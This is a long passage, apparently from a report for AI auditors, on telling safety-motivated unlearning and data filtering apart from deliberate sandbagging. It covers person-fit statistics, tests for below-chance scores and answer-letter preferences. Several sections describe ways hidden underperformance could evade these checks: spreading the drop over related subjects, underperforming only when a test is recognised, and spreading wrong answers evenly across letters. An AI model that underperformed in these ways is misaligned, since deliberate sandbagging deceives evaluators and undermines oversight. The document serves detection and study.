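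1. The developer collects a forget set of text about the dangerous topic and a retain set of ordinary text. For biology, Li and colleagues' forget set consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions. Their retain set came from Wikipedia.
2. The developer chooses one layer of the model and a random direction for its activations.
3. Further training adjusts the weights so that everything in the forget set produces activations close to a single point in that direction, while the retain set produces nearly the same activations as before.

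*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes the quantity that this training minimises as

loss = ‖new(forget text) − c·u‖² + β × ‖new(retain text) − old(retain text)‖²

"Old" and "new" are the chosen layer's activations before and after unlearning, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The random direction is u, and c sets how far along it the target activations lie. The first part, the forget term, reaches zero when all dangerous text produces identical activations, so the later layers can't distinguish one dangerous question from another. The second part, the retain term, grows when the activations for ordinary text drift from their original values, and β sets how much that drift counts. Li and colleagues found that changing weights in the chosen layer and the two before it was enough.

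They first published the method as CUT. Its target was the difference between the model's activations for two prompts, one calling it a novice at the topic and the other calling it an expert, rather than a random direction. The subject scores in the next table come from CUT. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, ran RMU itself on Zephyr-7B and got nearly the same overall results.

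### Damage around the target

Li and colleagues made two models unlearn biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the drawbacks.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
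| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

The MMLU average gives little sign of the damage, because virology supplies only about 1% of the questions.

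An auditor who checks each subject would find the drop in Zephyr's virology score. If scores on all the subjects are equally spread out, then with the worked example's weights (0.674 for biology and 0.257 for the rest of the battery), Zephyr's small losses on other subjects lower its expected virology score by only about 1 point. If its virology score matched the prediction before unlearning, it is now about 29 points too low, or nearly 6 residual SDs of 5 points each.

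Damage to a neighbouring subject makes the gap look smaller. Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security and 15 in college computer science. If an auditor predicts the first from the second with the same weights, the expected score falls by about 11 points, so the gap is 27 points instead of 38. (Zephyr's 3-point loss in college computer science is small enough to be chance.)

The choice of retain set probably explains some of the damage. Wikipedia articles on unrelated topics contain nothing that distinguishes introductory virology from dangerous virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but they used Wikipedia because the method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set and did not reteach the model the same knowledge.

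Jiang and colleagues similarly report that unlearning reduced the risk from dangerous science requests but could harm performance on tasks that need a lot of science.

### Forgetting economics, law or physics

Unlearning can also hurt a neighbouring subject more than the target. Liu and colleagues used RMU to remove three ordinary subjects from Zephyr-7B while trying to keep a closely related one.

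| Unlearned subject | Before | After | Subject to keep | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58.1 | 27.3 | Econometrics | 47.4 | 41.2 |
| Law | 45.0 | 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 74.1 | 37.0 |
| Physics | 41.8 | 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 | 29.2 |

Jurisprudence lost 37 points, twice as many as law did. This could mislead an auditor who uses jurisprudence to predict law. If jurisprudence had a weight of 0.674 in the prediction, the expected law score would fall by 25 points, to 20%, and the model's actual score of 27.8% would look slightly too high. The auditor would be more likely to notice that both scores had fallen sharply by comparing them with the general baseline.

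In Li and colleagues' own version of the experiment, unlearning law lowered the average score across all of MMLU from 58.6% to 50.8%. Unlearning economics or physics lowered it by only 2 to 3 points, so how far the damage spreads depends on the subject as well as the method.

Liu and colleagues' own method, ECO, avoids this damage by leaving the model's weights unchanged. A separate classifier checks whether each prompt concerns the forbidden subject. If it does, the software adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt before the model processes them. ECO cut scores on the three unlearned subjects to between 20% and 25% and did not change scores on the subjects to keep.

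### Harmless knowledge that survives

A model can unlearn dangerous instructions and still explain the harmless facts behind them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained two models, Llama-3.1 and Mistral, to unlearn harmful answers to 100 requests and refuse those requests instead. They then asked the models 100 harmless questions on related topics. Llama-3.1 still gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. For example, a model that had unlearned how to contaminate a city's water could still explain how a water supply works.

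This result is compatible with the collapse in virology. The harmless questions were fairly basic, and the researchers judged whether the answers were useful, not whether the model could pass a specialist exam. The forget set also covered much less of any one subject, because it contained a hundred harmful answers rather than thousands of research papers about viruses.

The forgetting spread to harmful requests outside Llama's forget set, where the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful answers on different topics produced similar activity inside the model, and they suggest that this is why forgetting one affected the others. The most affected material may therefore be outside the subject an auditor would check first.

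Llama's MMLU average fell slightly, from 67.8% to 67.4%. But the model refused 29.6% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 4.0%, so part of the side effect would show up only on a test that counts refusals.

### How developers filter training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological threats and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their full procedure has two stages:

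1. A language model lists key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. Software then searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this stage.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a chosen threshold are left out.

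The second stage keeps harmless documents that happen to mention, say, pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stronger filter that skipped this stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main training set and 9.4% from a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. The weaker filter used the classifier only on that final set and removed 5.0% of it. All the models trained on the same total amount of text.

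The filtered models scored at about chance on hazardous biology in the cloze format, which hides the list of options. Outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent overall loss. They measured this on 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Of the other four, they tested high school and college biology separately, as examples of harmless knowledge worth keeping, and excluded virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP.

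The finding of no loss does not cover virology, where scores fell most after unlearning. A filter that removes every document with two terms from virus research would probably lower the virology score too. An auditor can check this because O'Brien and colleagues have published both the filtered and the unfiltered models. The two kinds share an architecture and a training budget, so the difference between their virology scores would directly estimate the filter's effect.

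### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied filtering to a much larger model in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from its mid-training text (used between the main training and the final tuning) and from its reinforcement learning tasks, which reward a model for succeeding. It kept general programming in both.

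The filtered version failed about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but this drop in score is still small compared with the one RMU caused. General programming skill probably carries over to hacking, whereas facts about a particular virus are hard to work out from the rest of biology.

An auditor could easily miss a drop of 9.5 points. With a residual SD of 5 points, a check of 57 subjects would catch it about 11% of the time. If the auditor had named this test in advance and accepted a 5% risk of a false flag, the chance of catching it would be about 60%. The real chances are probably lower, because scores on hacking tests are harder to predict than exam scores. Moonshot's comparison of two similar versions is much more informative than a prediction from other companies' models.

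### Does the shape of the damage reveal its cause?

Unlearning methods leave three kinds of score profile. ECO lowers one subject to near chance and leaves its neighbours untouched. RMU lowers the target subject but also damages the subjects closest to it. Cruder methods, such as SSD, make the model worse at nearly everything. SSD weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Liu and colleagues tried all three methods on Zephyr-7B.

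| Method | Shape | WMDP biology (64.2 before) | All MMLU subjects (58.9 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | Sharp hole | 24.7 | 58.9 |
| RMU | Hole with damaged edges | 29.7 | 57.5 |
| SSD | Broad dip | 50.2 | 40.7 |

SSD lowered the model's score by more points on MMLU as a whole than on hazardous biology. An auditor who predicted the biology score from the other scores might not flag it as too low.

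The pattern of scores across neighbouring subjects can't distinguish disclosed safety work from concealment. If a developer runs RMU on a model, the scores will be exactly the same whether or not the developer announces it. A sharp drop confined to one subject suggests a mechanism that detects that subject, because ignorance rarely stops so neatly at a subject's boundary, but the mechanism could be a published safety filter or a secret password lock. Lower scores on neighbouring subjects aren't a sign of honesty either, since a developer who expected an audit might prefer them to make the gap look smaller.

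The pattern of low scores is more useful once the developer has said what it did. If a developer reports filtering out hazardous biology, the auditor should expect low scores in virology and perhaps medical genetics. A low score in computer security would need another explanation. If the developer says it used a crude keyword filter, a virology score near chance would also need another explanation if high school and college biology scores were completely unchanged.

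### Suppressed or erased?

Unlearned knowledge may still be in the model. RMU's forget term rewards a model for scrambling its activations, which it can do without losing facts stored elsewhere in its weights. Li and colleagues could not extract the answers from the activations with a classifier, but the knowledge may still be recoverable in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the effects of circuit breaking, a related method, but did not restore the missing knowledge in models trained on filtered data.

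Compressing a model can also bring back some of the knowledge that unlearning removed. Developers often make models cheaper to run through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 in 4-bit quantization). Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that unlearning often spreads tiny changes over billions of weights, and that rounding erases many of them. They calculate that unlearning across all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights can change each one by at most about 0.000002 if the model is to keep its other abilities. The allowed values are at least 0.0008 apart.

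Sadhu and colleagues found only modest recovery in their own tests. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the forget set, cut Llama's hazardous biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%. Compression then raised it to 31.0%, recovering about a tenth of the loss. With the same method, a Qwen model showed no recovery. The whole loss should have come back if rounding had erased every change, but some weights probably lie so close to a boundary that even a tiny change pushes them to the next allowed value. They also cite earlier work that found recoveries of up to 83%.

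They did not test RMU, but they group it with methods that redirect a model's activity and leave the stored knowledge intact. They wrongly describe it as making no changes to the weights. They did test LUNAR, another redirecting method, and measured how much it changed the connections the model had used to answer the hazardous questions. On a scale from 0 (intact) to 1 (fully dismantled), LUNAR scored about 0.04. But LUNAR lowered the hazardous biology score only to 62.1%, so this result is weak evidence about methods that suppress knowledge more thoroughly.

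Checking how a model responds to a test's unintended clues can help an auditor tell missing knowledge from interference. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. A model that knows no hazardous biology but is good at multiple-choice tests could therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. RMU brings models down to about 30%, so it seems to disrupt their use of such clues as well as their knowledge.

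The other is an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the passage that contained each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use information they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the passage. Failure on an open-book test therefore suggests that something is interfering with the model's answers. The auditor can't tell from that failure whether the interference is a safety measure, and a sandbagging model might pass or fail.

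### What a developer needs to disclose

A general statement that a developer filtered harmful data is not enough to correct an expected score. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how, how much, or how they checked the result. An auditor would need to know:

- which topics the developer targeted, and whether it used filtering, unlearning or a filter outside the model
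- at which stage of training it acted, and how much text it removed or which text it used for unlearning
- how the model scores with and without the measure, on the target and on neighbouring subjects, with the same questions and software
- whether the scores come from the released version, including any compression

The most important evidence is the model's scores with and without unlearning or filtering. In the worked example, the expected virology score is 73%, the residual SD is 5 points and the model scores 55%. Suppose the developer shows that filtering lowered the model's virology score by 12 points, give or take 3. The expected score becomes 61%, with an SD of √(5² + 3²) = 5.8 points, and the remaining gap of 6 points is unremarkable. If the developer could attribute only 3 points to filtering, a gap of 15 points would remain unexplained.

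The auditor must also correct the predictors. If unlearning has lowered the college biology score, the auditor should predict the virology score from the college biology score before unlearning. Otherwise the auditor would allow for the damage twice, first through the lower prediction and again through the developer's correction.

Unlearning is easier to verify than filtering. A developer that uses unlearning starts with a complete model, which it can let an auditor test under controlled access. Li and colleagues propose similar access for approved researchers who need the removed knowledge. A developer that filters its data from the start may never have trained an unfiltered version, and training one only for comparison could cost as much as training the original. It could instead train two smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, though filtering may affect a small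 model differently from the full-sized one.

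## Can answers to individual questions reveal what subject scores miss?

A model that holds back on some questions may miss easy ones while getting harder ones right, so its individual answers can reveal underperformance even when every subject score looks normal. In a test on refusals, checking for this pattern caught at least 90% of the runs in which a prompt changed a model's behaviour on only some questions. The check also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

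### Item response theory

To look for this pattern, an auditor needs to know how hard each question is for language models. Item response theory, a method from human testing, estimates this together with each model's ability. In its two-parameter form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a model one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3.

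The auditor first estimates a and b for every question from the reference models' right and wrong answers, then holds those values fixed and finds the ability that makes the audited model's answers most likely. If all the questions have the same discrimination, this is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Otherwise, questions with higher discrimination count for more.

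Ability estimates stay comparable when models answer different questions, so an auditor can leave out questions that a filter blocked. An auditor can also estimate a separate ability for each subject. Land and Bikel did this for 32 groups of questions, then subtracted each model's average ability from its ability in each group. This gives a version of the residual based on answers to individual questions. Reward models, which developers build to judge other models' answers, typically differed from their own average by 0.2 to 0.5 units. They did better on tests of judging answers and worse on mathematics.

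Human exams have thousands of test-takers, while a study of language models may have only one or two hundred models, so its estimates for each question are less reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting their models in half and picking the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on one safety benchmark and 38% on another. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

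Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly does not add a new test-taker. Recording the probability that each model gives to the right option helps more. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the question estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right and wrong answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a 2026 paper that used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, cautions that its estimates may not hold for frontier models.

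### Person fit

Person fit measures how well a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers matches its estimated ability. One of the most popular person-fit statistics is l_z. It compares the log-probability of the test-taker's exact answers with the average for honest test-takers of the same ability, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes the difference as a sum in which each question contributes

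(x − P) × log(P / (1 − P))

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the expected chance of a right answer.

Suppose two models, F and G, each get three of five questions right. All five questions have a discrimination of 1. The table shows the expected chance of a correct answer to each question at an ability of 0. These chances add up to 3, which matches each model's score, so both models have an estimated ability of 0.

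| Difficulty | Expected chance | F's answer | Contribution | G's answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 90% | Right | +0.22 | Wrong | −1.98 |
| −1.39 | 80% | Right | +0.28 | Wrong | −1.11 |
| −0.85 | 70% | Right | +0.25 | Right | +0.25 |
| +0.41 | 40% | Wrong | +0.16 | Right | −0.24 |
| +1.39 | 20% | Wrong | +0.28 | Right | −1.11 |

The contributions add up to about 1.2 for F and −4.2 for G. The standard deviation of this sum is 1.11, the square root of the total of P(1 − P) × [log(P / (1 − P))]² over the questions. Dividing by it gives an l_z of 1.1 for F and −3.8 for G. F and G have identical scores, but F's exact pattern of answers has a probability of 24% and G's has a probability of 0.1%.

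If an auditor uses a bell curve to decide how low l_z must be to flag a test-taker, the cutoff will flag fewer honest test-takers than intended. Their values vary less than a bell curve predicts because the auditor estimates ability from the same answers used to compute l_z. A known correction, for which Sinharay gives a simpler derivation, changes G's value from −3.8 to −3.9. The auditor can also set the cutoff using the l_z values of many honest models, as with residuals.

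### A held-down subject in a mixed test

Suppose a test has ten subjects, each with ten easy questions and ten hard ones. A model would normally have a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 40% chance on each hard one, so it would score 65% in every subject. On virology, however, it guesses at random and scores 25%.

If all the questions have a discrimination of 1, the model's estimated ability falls by only 0.24 units, because its other answers are unchanged. At that ability, it should still get 88% of the easy virology questions right. Its l_z will be about −1.5 on average. An auditor using a bell-curve cutoff of −1.28 would flag about 10% of honest models and catch this one about 60% of the time.

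The subject score is better evidence than the individual answers in this case. The virology score is 40 points lower than the scores on related subjects suggest, and luck on 20 questions typically shifts a score by only about 9 points.

Person fit is more useful when the affected questions do not correspond to one of the auditor's subjects. Suppose the model guesses on one easy and one hard question in each of the ten subjects, perhaps because those questions contain a particular phrase. Each subject score falls by only 4 points on average, too little to notice, but l_z is about −1.5 because it depends on which questions the model gets wrong, regardless of how the auditor groups them.

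### A test on refusals

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. Refusing counted as the right answer, so "ability" meant a tendency to refuse. The researchers told models in system prompts that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, which made the models look safer than usual.

The prompts came in three styles (a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive) and three scopes. Uniform prompts applied to every request, targeted prompts only to requests in the category of harm where the model was weakest, and triggered prompts only to requests containing a certain phrase.

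The researchers set the cutoff at an l_z of −0.87, which flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. The bell-curve cutoff of −1.28 would have flagged fewer. The person-fit check used neither the model's normal answers nor any information about which runs had the special prompt.

| Scope | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
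| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person fit missed most uniform runs because a model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary, stricter model. The rates are imprecise because each scope had only about 30 runs. For the targeted runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. A shorter test may be enough. With 100 requests instead of 196, person fit flagged all 11 of the plain targeted runs and 1 of the 11 plain uniform runs.

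These results concern refusals, and person fit might work less well on tests of knowledge, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which makes its pattern of answers noisier. The experimenters also used prompts to change the models' behaviour, and they acknowledge that models prompted this way may be easier to catch than scheming models that vary their answers to avoid detection.

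### Comparison with past ability

Uniform changes are easier to see when the auditor has an earlier result for the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability again from 40 requests and flagged any change large enough for a test of that length to detect reliably. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that person fit had missed.

The uniform prompts typically shifted the estimate by 1.69 units, while the targeted and triggered prompts shifted it by 0.24 to 0.35. The two checks therefore complement each other, and together they caught between 94% and 97% of the runs in every scope. The combined check also flags at least 10% of ordinary models, because person fit alone flags that many. If 10 of 1,000 models were underperforming, the combined check would catch 9 or 10 of them and also flag about 99 or more ordinary models.

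A new model has no earlier result to compare against, and an earlier result doesn't help if the model was already underperforming then. The testing conditions must also match. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, they found systematic shifts in ability between the two testing procedures.

A company may also change the model or software behind a service without changing the service's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one service twice, two months apart, and its results differed on 33.6% of the questions in a truthfulness test. Ordinary variation would explain differences on about 2%. An auditor who keeps a model's individual answers can check for such changes before treating a drop in ability as underperformance.

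### Odd patterns without concealment

Honest models can also fail easy questions and pass hard ones. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 1,100 medical questions, 100 in each of 11 topics. They kept the 645 questions that measured their topic consistently and fitted the two-parameter formula to each topic separately. They then flagged every model-topic pair with a person-fit value below −1.96.

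Weak models had far more of these odd patterns than strong ones, although the experimenters had not told any model to underperform. For example, a version of CodeLlama adapted for writing blockchain programs got 9.6% of the easy questions right and 13.7% of the medium ones. But another weak model, Mistral 7B, showed the expected decline, from 73.1% on the easiest questions to 2.6% on the hardest.

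Luo and colleagues suggest that models with odd patterns respond to the surface format of a question more than to its difficulty, but they leave the cause open. Lucky guesses could explain part of the result. Among weak models, the flagged patterns mostly included at least three right answers to questions that fewer than 20% of models got right. The two-parameter formula ignores guessing, so it may give a weak model a 2% chance on a four-option question that a blind guess would get right 25% of the time. Each lucky guess on such a question would lower the sum behind l_z by 3.8. A three-parameter version avoids this by setting a minimum chance of success.

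Some strong models did worse on the easiest questions than on slightly harder ones. OpenAI's codex-mini, which ranked third, got 88.5% of the easiest questions right and 98.1% of the next-easiest group. The testing software accepted only answers in a clear format, so some of these errors may have been formatting failures. Wrong answer keys can also cause correct answers to be marked as errors.

An auditor should therefore take the cutoff from honest models of similar ability, because a cutoff based on all models would flag too many weak ones. The auditor should also read the easy questions that the model missed, to rule out faulty answer keys and formatting errors.

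### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists test for faked memory loss by asking questions about an event, each with one right and one wrong option. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so someone who scores well below half probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. With 100 questions, guessing gives a score of 40 or lower only about 3% of the time.

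*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that forced choice tests catch 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies and correctly clear about 95% of genuine cases. Many fakers escape because they deliberately mix right and wrong answers. The paper also describes an experiment in which fakers did worse than chance on easy questions and closer to chance on hard ones. Honest people instead do best on easy questions and fall towards chance as the questions get harder.

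A model guessing at random on MMLU's virology questions would have less than a 1% chance of scoring about 17% or lower. Checking for scores that low would not detect a model that hides its knowledge by guessing.

Cacioli tried the method on scores from the three small models described earlier, which had been told to underperform. Each of the four subjects had 500 ten-option questions, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 scores was significantly below that, and the lowest was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B in law.

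Two of the models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more specific. When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%. Both had mostly ignored the general instruction to underperform, so their normal scores under that instruction are weak evidence about the below-chance test. Llama had followed the general instruction, but its scores stayed above or close to chance even with the specific one.

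### A preference for certain letters

When instructed to underperform, Llama lowered its scores by favouring certain answer letters. It chose E for 32% of the questions and F for 26%, when an even spread would be 10% each. As a result, its score rose by 33 points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

The wrong options at E and F might have been more tempting. Cacioli (2026) checked this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by moving every option to a different letter and repeating the test. Llama still chose E about half the time, as it had with the original order in this second experiment. It got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. When answering honestly, it got 38% right overall.

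The evidence on individual questions was less clear. Llama gave the same letter before and after the change on only 37% of them, below the 50% Cacioli had required in advance as proof of a fixed preference. So the options still influenced its choices, even though the overall spread of letters barely changed.

*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a third experiment, which compared six instructions on two Llama models. Some instructions made the models favour one answer letter, though they still did better on easier questions. A vague instruction lowered their scores with little change in how often they chose each letter, so an auditor who checked only the letters would have missed the effect.

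An auditor could compare the answer letters a model chooses in virology with those it chooses in neighbouring subjects. The comparison needs no access to the model's weights, but nobody has established how often it would wrongly flag honest models. Small models can favour a letter even when answering honestly, as Phi did when it chose J for 19% of questions in the first experiment. A more capable model could also avoid detection by choosing wrong answers based on their content and spreading them evenly across the letters.

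## What if the underperformance is spread over related subjects?

The test can miss underperformance that is spread over related subjects. An auditor predicts a virology score from scores in biology and other subjects, so if those scores fall too, the predicted score also falls. Most of the gap between the predicted and actual scores then disappears, and the model looks like an ordinary weaker model. In the worked example, an 18-point drop in virology puts the score 3.5 SDs below the prediction when no other score changes, but as little as 1.5 SDs below it when the other scores also fall.

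### How unusual is the whole profile?

A residual judges one score at a time. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole profile is, given the correlations between subjects. For one predictor and one target, both in SDs from the reference average, it is

distance² = predictor² + (residual / residual SD)²

Suppose the two subjects correlate at 0.9. A model 1 SD above average on both has a distance of 1.03, because the second score is about what the first implies. A model 1 SD above average on one and 1 SD below on the other has a distance of 4.5. With more subjects, the formula is

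distance² = z S⁻¹ zᵀ

where z is the list of scores and S is the table of correlations among all the subjects, including the target.

The auditor can use the same formula to measure a drop by entering how much each score fell instead of the scores themselves. The result is how many SDs apart the lowered profile and the honest one would be on the best linear test for that particular drop.

### The least visible drop

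Let the target fall by d and the predictor by x, both in ordinary SDs, and let r be their correlation. The fall in the predictor lowers the expected score by rx, so the gap is d − rx and

distance² = x² + (d − rx)² / (1 − r²)

If the predictor does not fall, x is 0 and the distance is d/√(1 − r²), which is the drop measured in residual SDs. The distance is smallest when x = rd. The first term is then r²d² and the second is (1 − r²)d², so they sum to d² and the distance is d, the drop measured in ordinary SDs. A smaller fall in the predictor would leave a wider gap between the actual and predicted scores, and a larger fall would make the predictor's own score look more unusual.

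With several predictors, R² replaces r², and the drop is hardest to detect when each predictor falls by d times its correlation with the target. The signal is then √(1 − R²) times what it would be if only the target had fallen.

In the virology example, 18 points is about 1.5 ordinary SDs and R-squared is 0.82. The factor is therefore 0.42, and the signal shrinks from 3.5 to 1.5. Biology and the rest of the battery each fall by about 1.3 SDs. The table shows what the auditor would see, with biology and rest-of-battery scores in SDs from the average.

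| | Biology | Rest of battery | Virology | Expected virology | Gap | Distance from average profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | +1.2 | +1.0 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Drop in virology only | +1.2 | +1.0 | 55% | 73% | −18 points | 3.7 |
| Drop spread over all three | −0.1 | −0.3 | 55% | 58% | −3 points | 0.7 |

After the spread drop, the model's profile is closer to the average than its real profile is. Even an auditor who knew the exact shape of the drop could do no better than compare the raw virology score with the reference average, and that comparison would mostly flag weak models. The exact amounts hardly matter, since the drop would still stand out by only about 1.5 SDs if all three scores fell by 1.5 SDs.

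More accurate predictions do not help in the worst case, because R-squared does not affect the size of the drop in ordinary SDs. If the auditor names virology in advance and accepts a 5% risk of a false flag, the smallest drop they can catch 80% of the time is 12 points when only virology falls and 30 points in the worst case.

Checking the whole profile's distance is a poor substitute for checking the residual. With 57 subjects, the squared distance of an honest model averages 57, and if scores were normally distributed, 5% of honest models would exceed about 76. A drop of 3.5 residual SDs in one subject adds only about 12, and a drop of 1.5 residual SDs spread over related subjects adds about 2. The cutoff of 76 is also unreliable, because Smola found that MMLU profiles as a whole depart from the normal distribution, as the separate subjects do.

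### The price of looking weaker

A drop confined to virology would do a developer little harm, since few customers need expertise in virology. Spreading the drop over related subjects would do much more. If scores on the other subjects also have an SD of 12 points, the model in the example would lose about 16 points in biology and 15 on the rest of the battery. Users would find it worse at ordinary work, and its published results would trail its competitors'.

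Outsiders could also notice that the model is weak for its training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, predicted the logits of 809 models' MMLU-Pro scores from training compute, release period and developer. These three factors explained 53% of the variance across all the models and 64% among those from major developers, so the residual SD is 0.69 or 0.60 of an ordinary SD, respectively. If MMLU-Pro is representative of the rest of the battery, a fall of 1.3 SDs is about 1.8 or 2.1 residual SDs.

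That is more than the 1.5 from inside the battery, but it would still be weak evidence, because honest models differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On their trend line, that corresponds to about 1.3 logits, the difference between scores of 50% and 78%. On a competition mathematics test, the ratio was 186.

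The compute figures for many proprietary models are outside estimates, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about today's leading systems. It also gives each major developer its own average efficiency, so if a developer suppressed the scores of every model it released, the shortfall would count as poor engineering.

An earlier version of the same model is a closer comparison. In the refusal experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, comparing models with their own past results detected most of the uniform changes that person fit missed. But a new version normally improves, so the auditor must estimate how much it should have improved, and a model that holds back only part of its improvement will still appear to have improved.

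### What if it happens only in tests?

The argument that underperforming makes a model less useful doesn't hold if the model underperforms only when someone is testing it, because its users still get full performance.

The reply works only if models can tell tests from ordinary use, and they often can. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests included capability tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition. The model seemed to base most of these judgements on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

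This shows that a model can easily draw the distinction when asked, but not that GPT-5.2 draws it unprompted during an exam, or that doing so would change its answers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of recognition, warns that such recognition could make evaluations underestimate or overestimate the property they measure.

The reply therefore explains why most users wouldn't notice the underperformance, but other drawbacks remain. Published benchmark results come from tests, so they would still be low, and the model would still look weak for its compute and compared with its predecessor. Some users would notice too. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. A model that underperformed whenever it classified a conversation as a test would also give these users worse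 answers, in about one real conversation in 19.

If a model underperforms only in tests, its performance there will also differ from its performance in use. Williams and colleagues describe a way to look for such differences before release. They take real conversations with an earlier model, keep everything up to a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic, far closer than the results of conventional tests.

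They used the method to predict how often a model would misbehave, not how much it knew. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although one behaviour was 21 times more common than predicted. To measure knowledge, an auditor would have to grade the model's answers to real questions that have no answer key, then check whether it did worse on exam questions of similar difficulty. Ordinary traffic may contain too few virology questions for this, but it should contain plenty about school and college biology, where a drop spread over related subjects would also appear.

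Most auditors can't see a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those predicted from recent private data.

### Baselines at several distances

An auditor can't know in advance how far a drop has spread, so it makes sense to use the neighbour baseline, the general baseline and at least one that is even more distant.

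The table shows how far below each of three baselines a model would score after an 18-point drop in virology, measured in residual SDs. The model would otherwise match every prediction. The last column assumes that compute, release period and developer predict virology as well as they predict MMLU-Pro among major developers.

| Scores that fall | Biology and rest of battery (SD 5.0 points) | Rest of battery only (SD 6.3) | Compute, period and developer (SD 7.2) |
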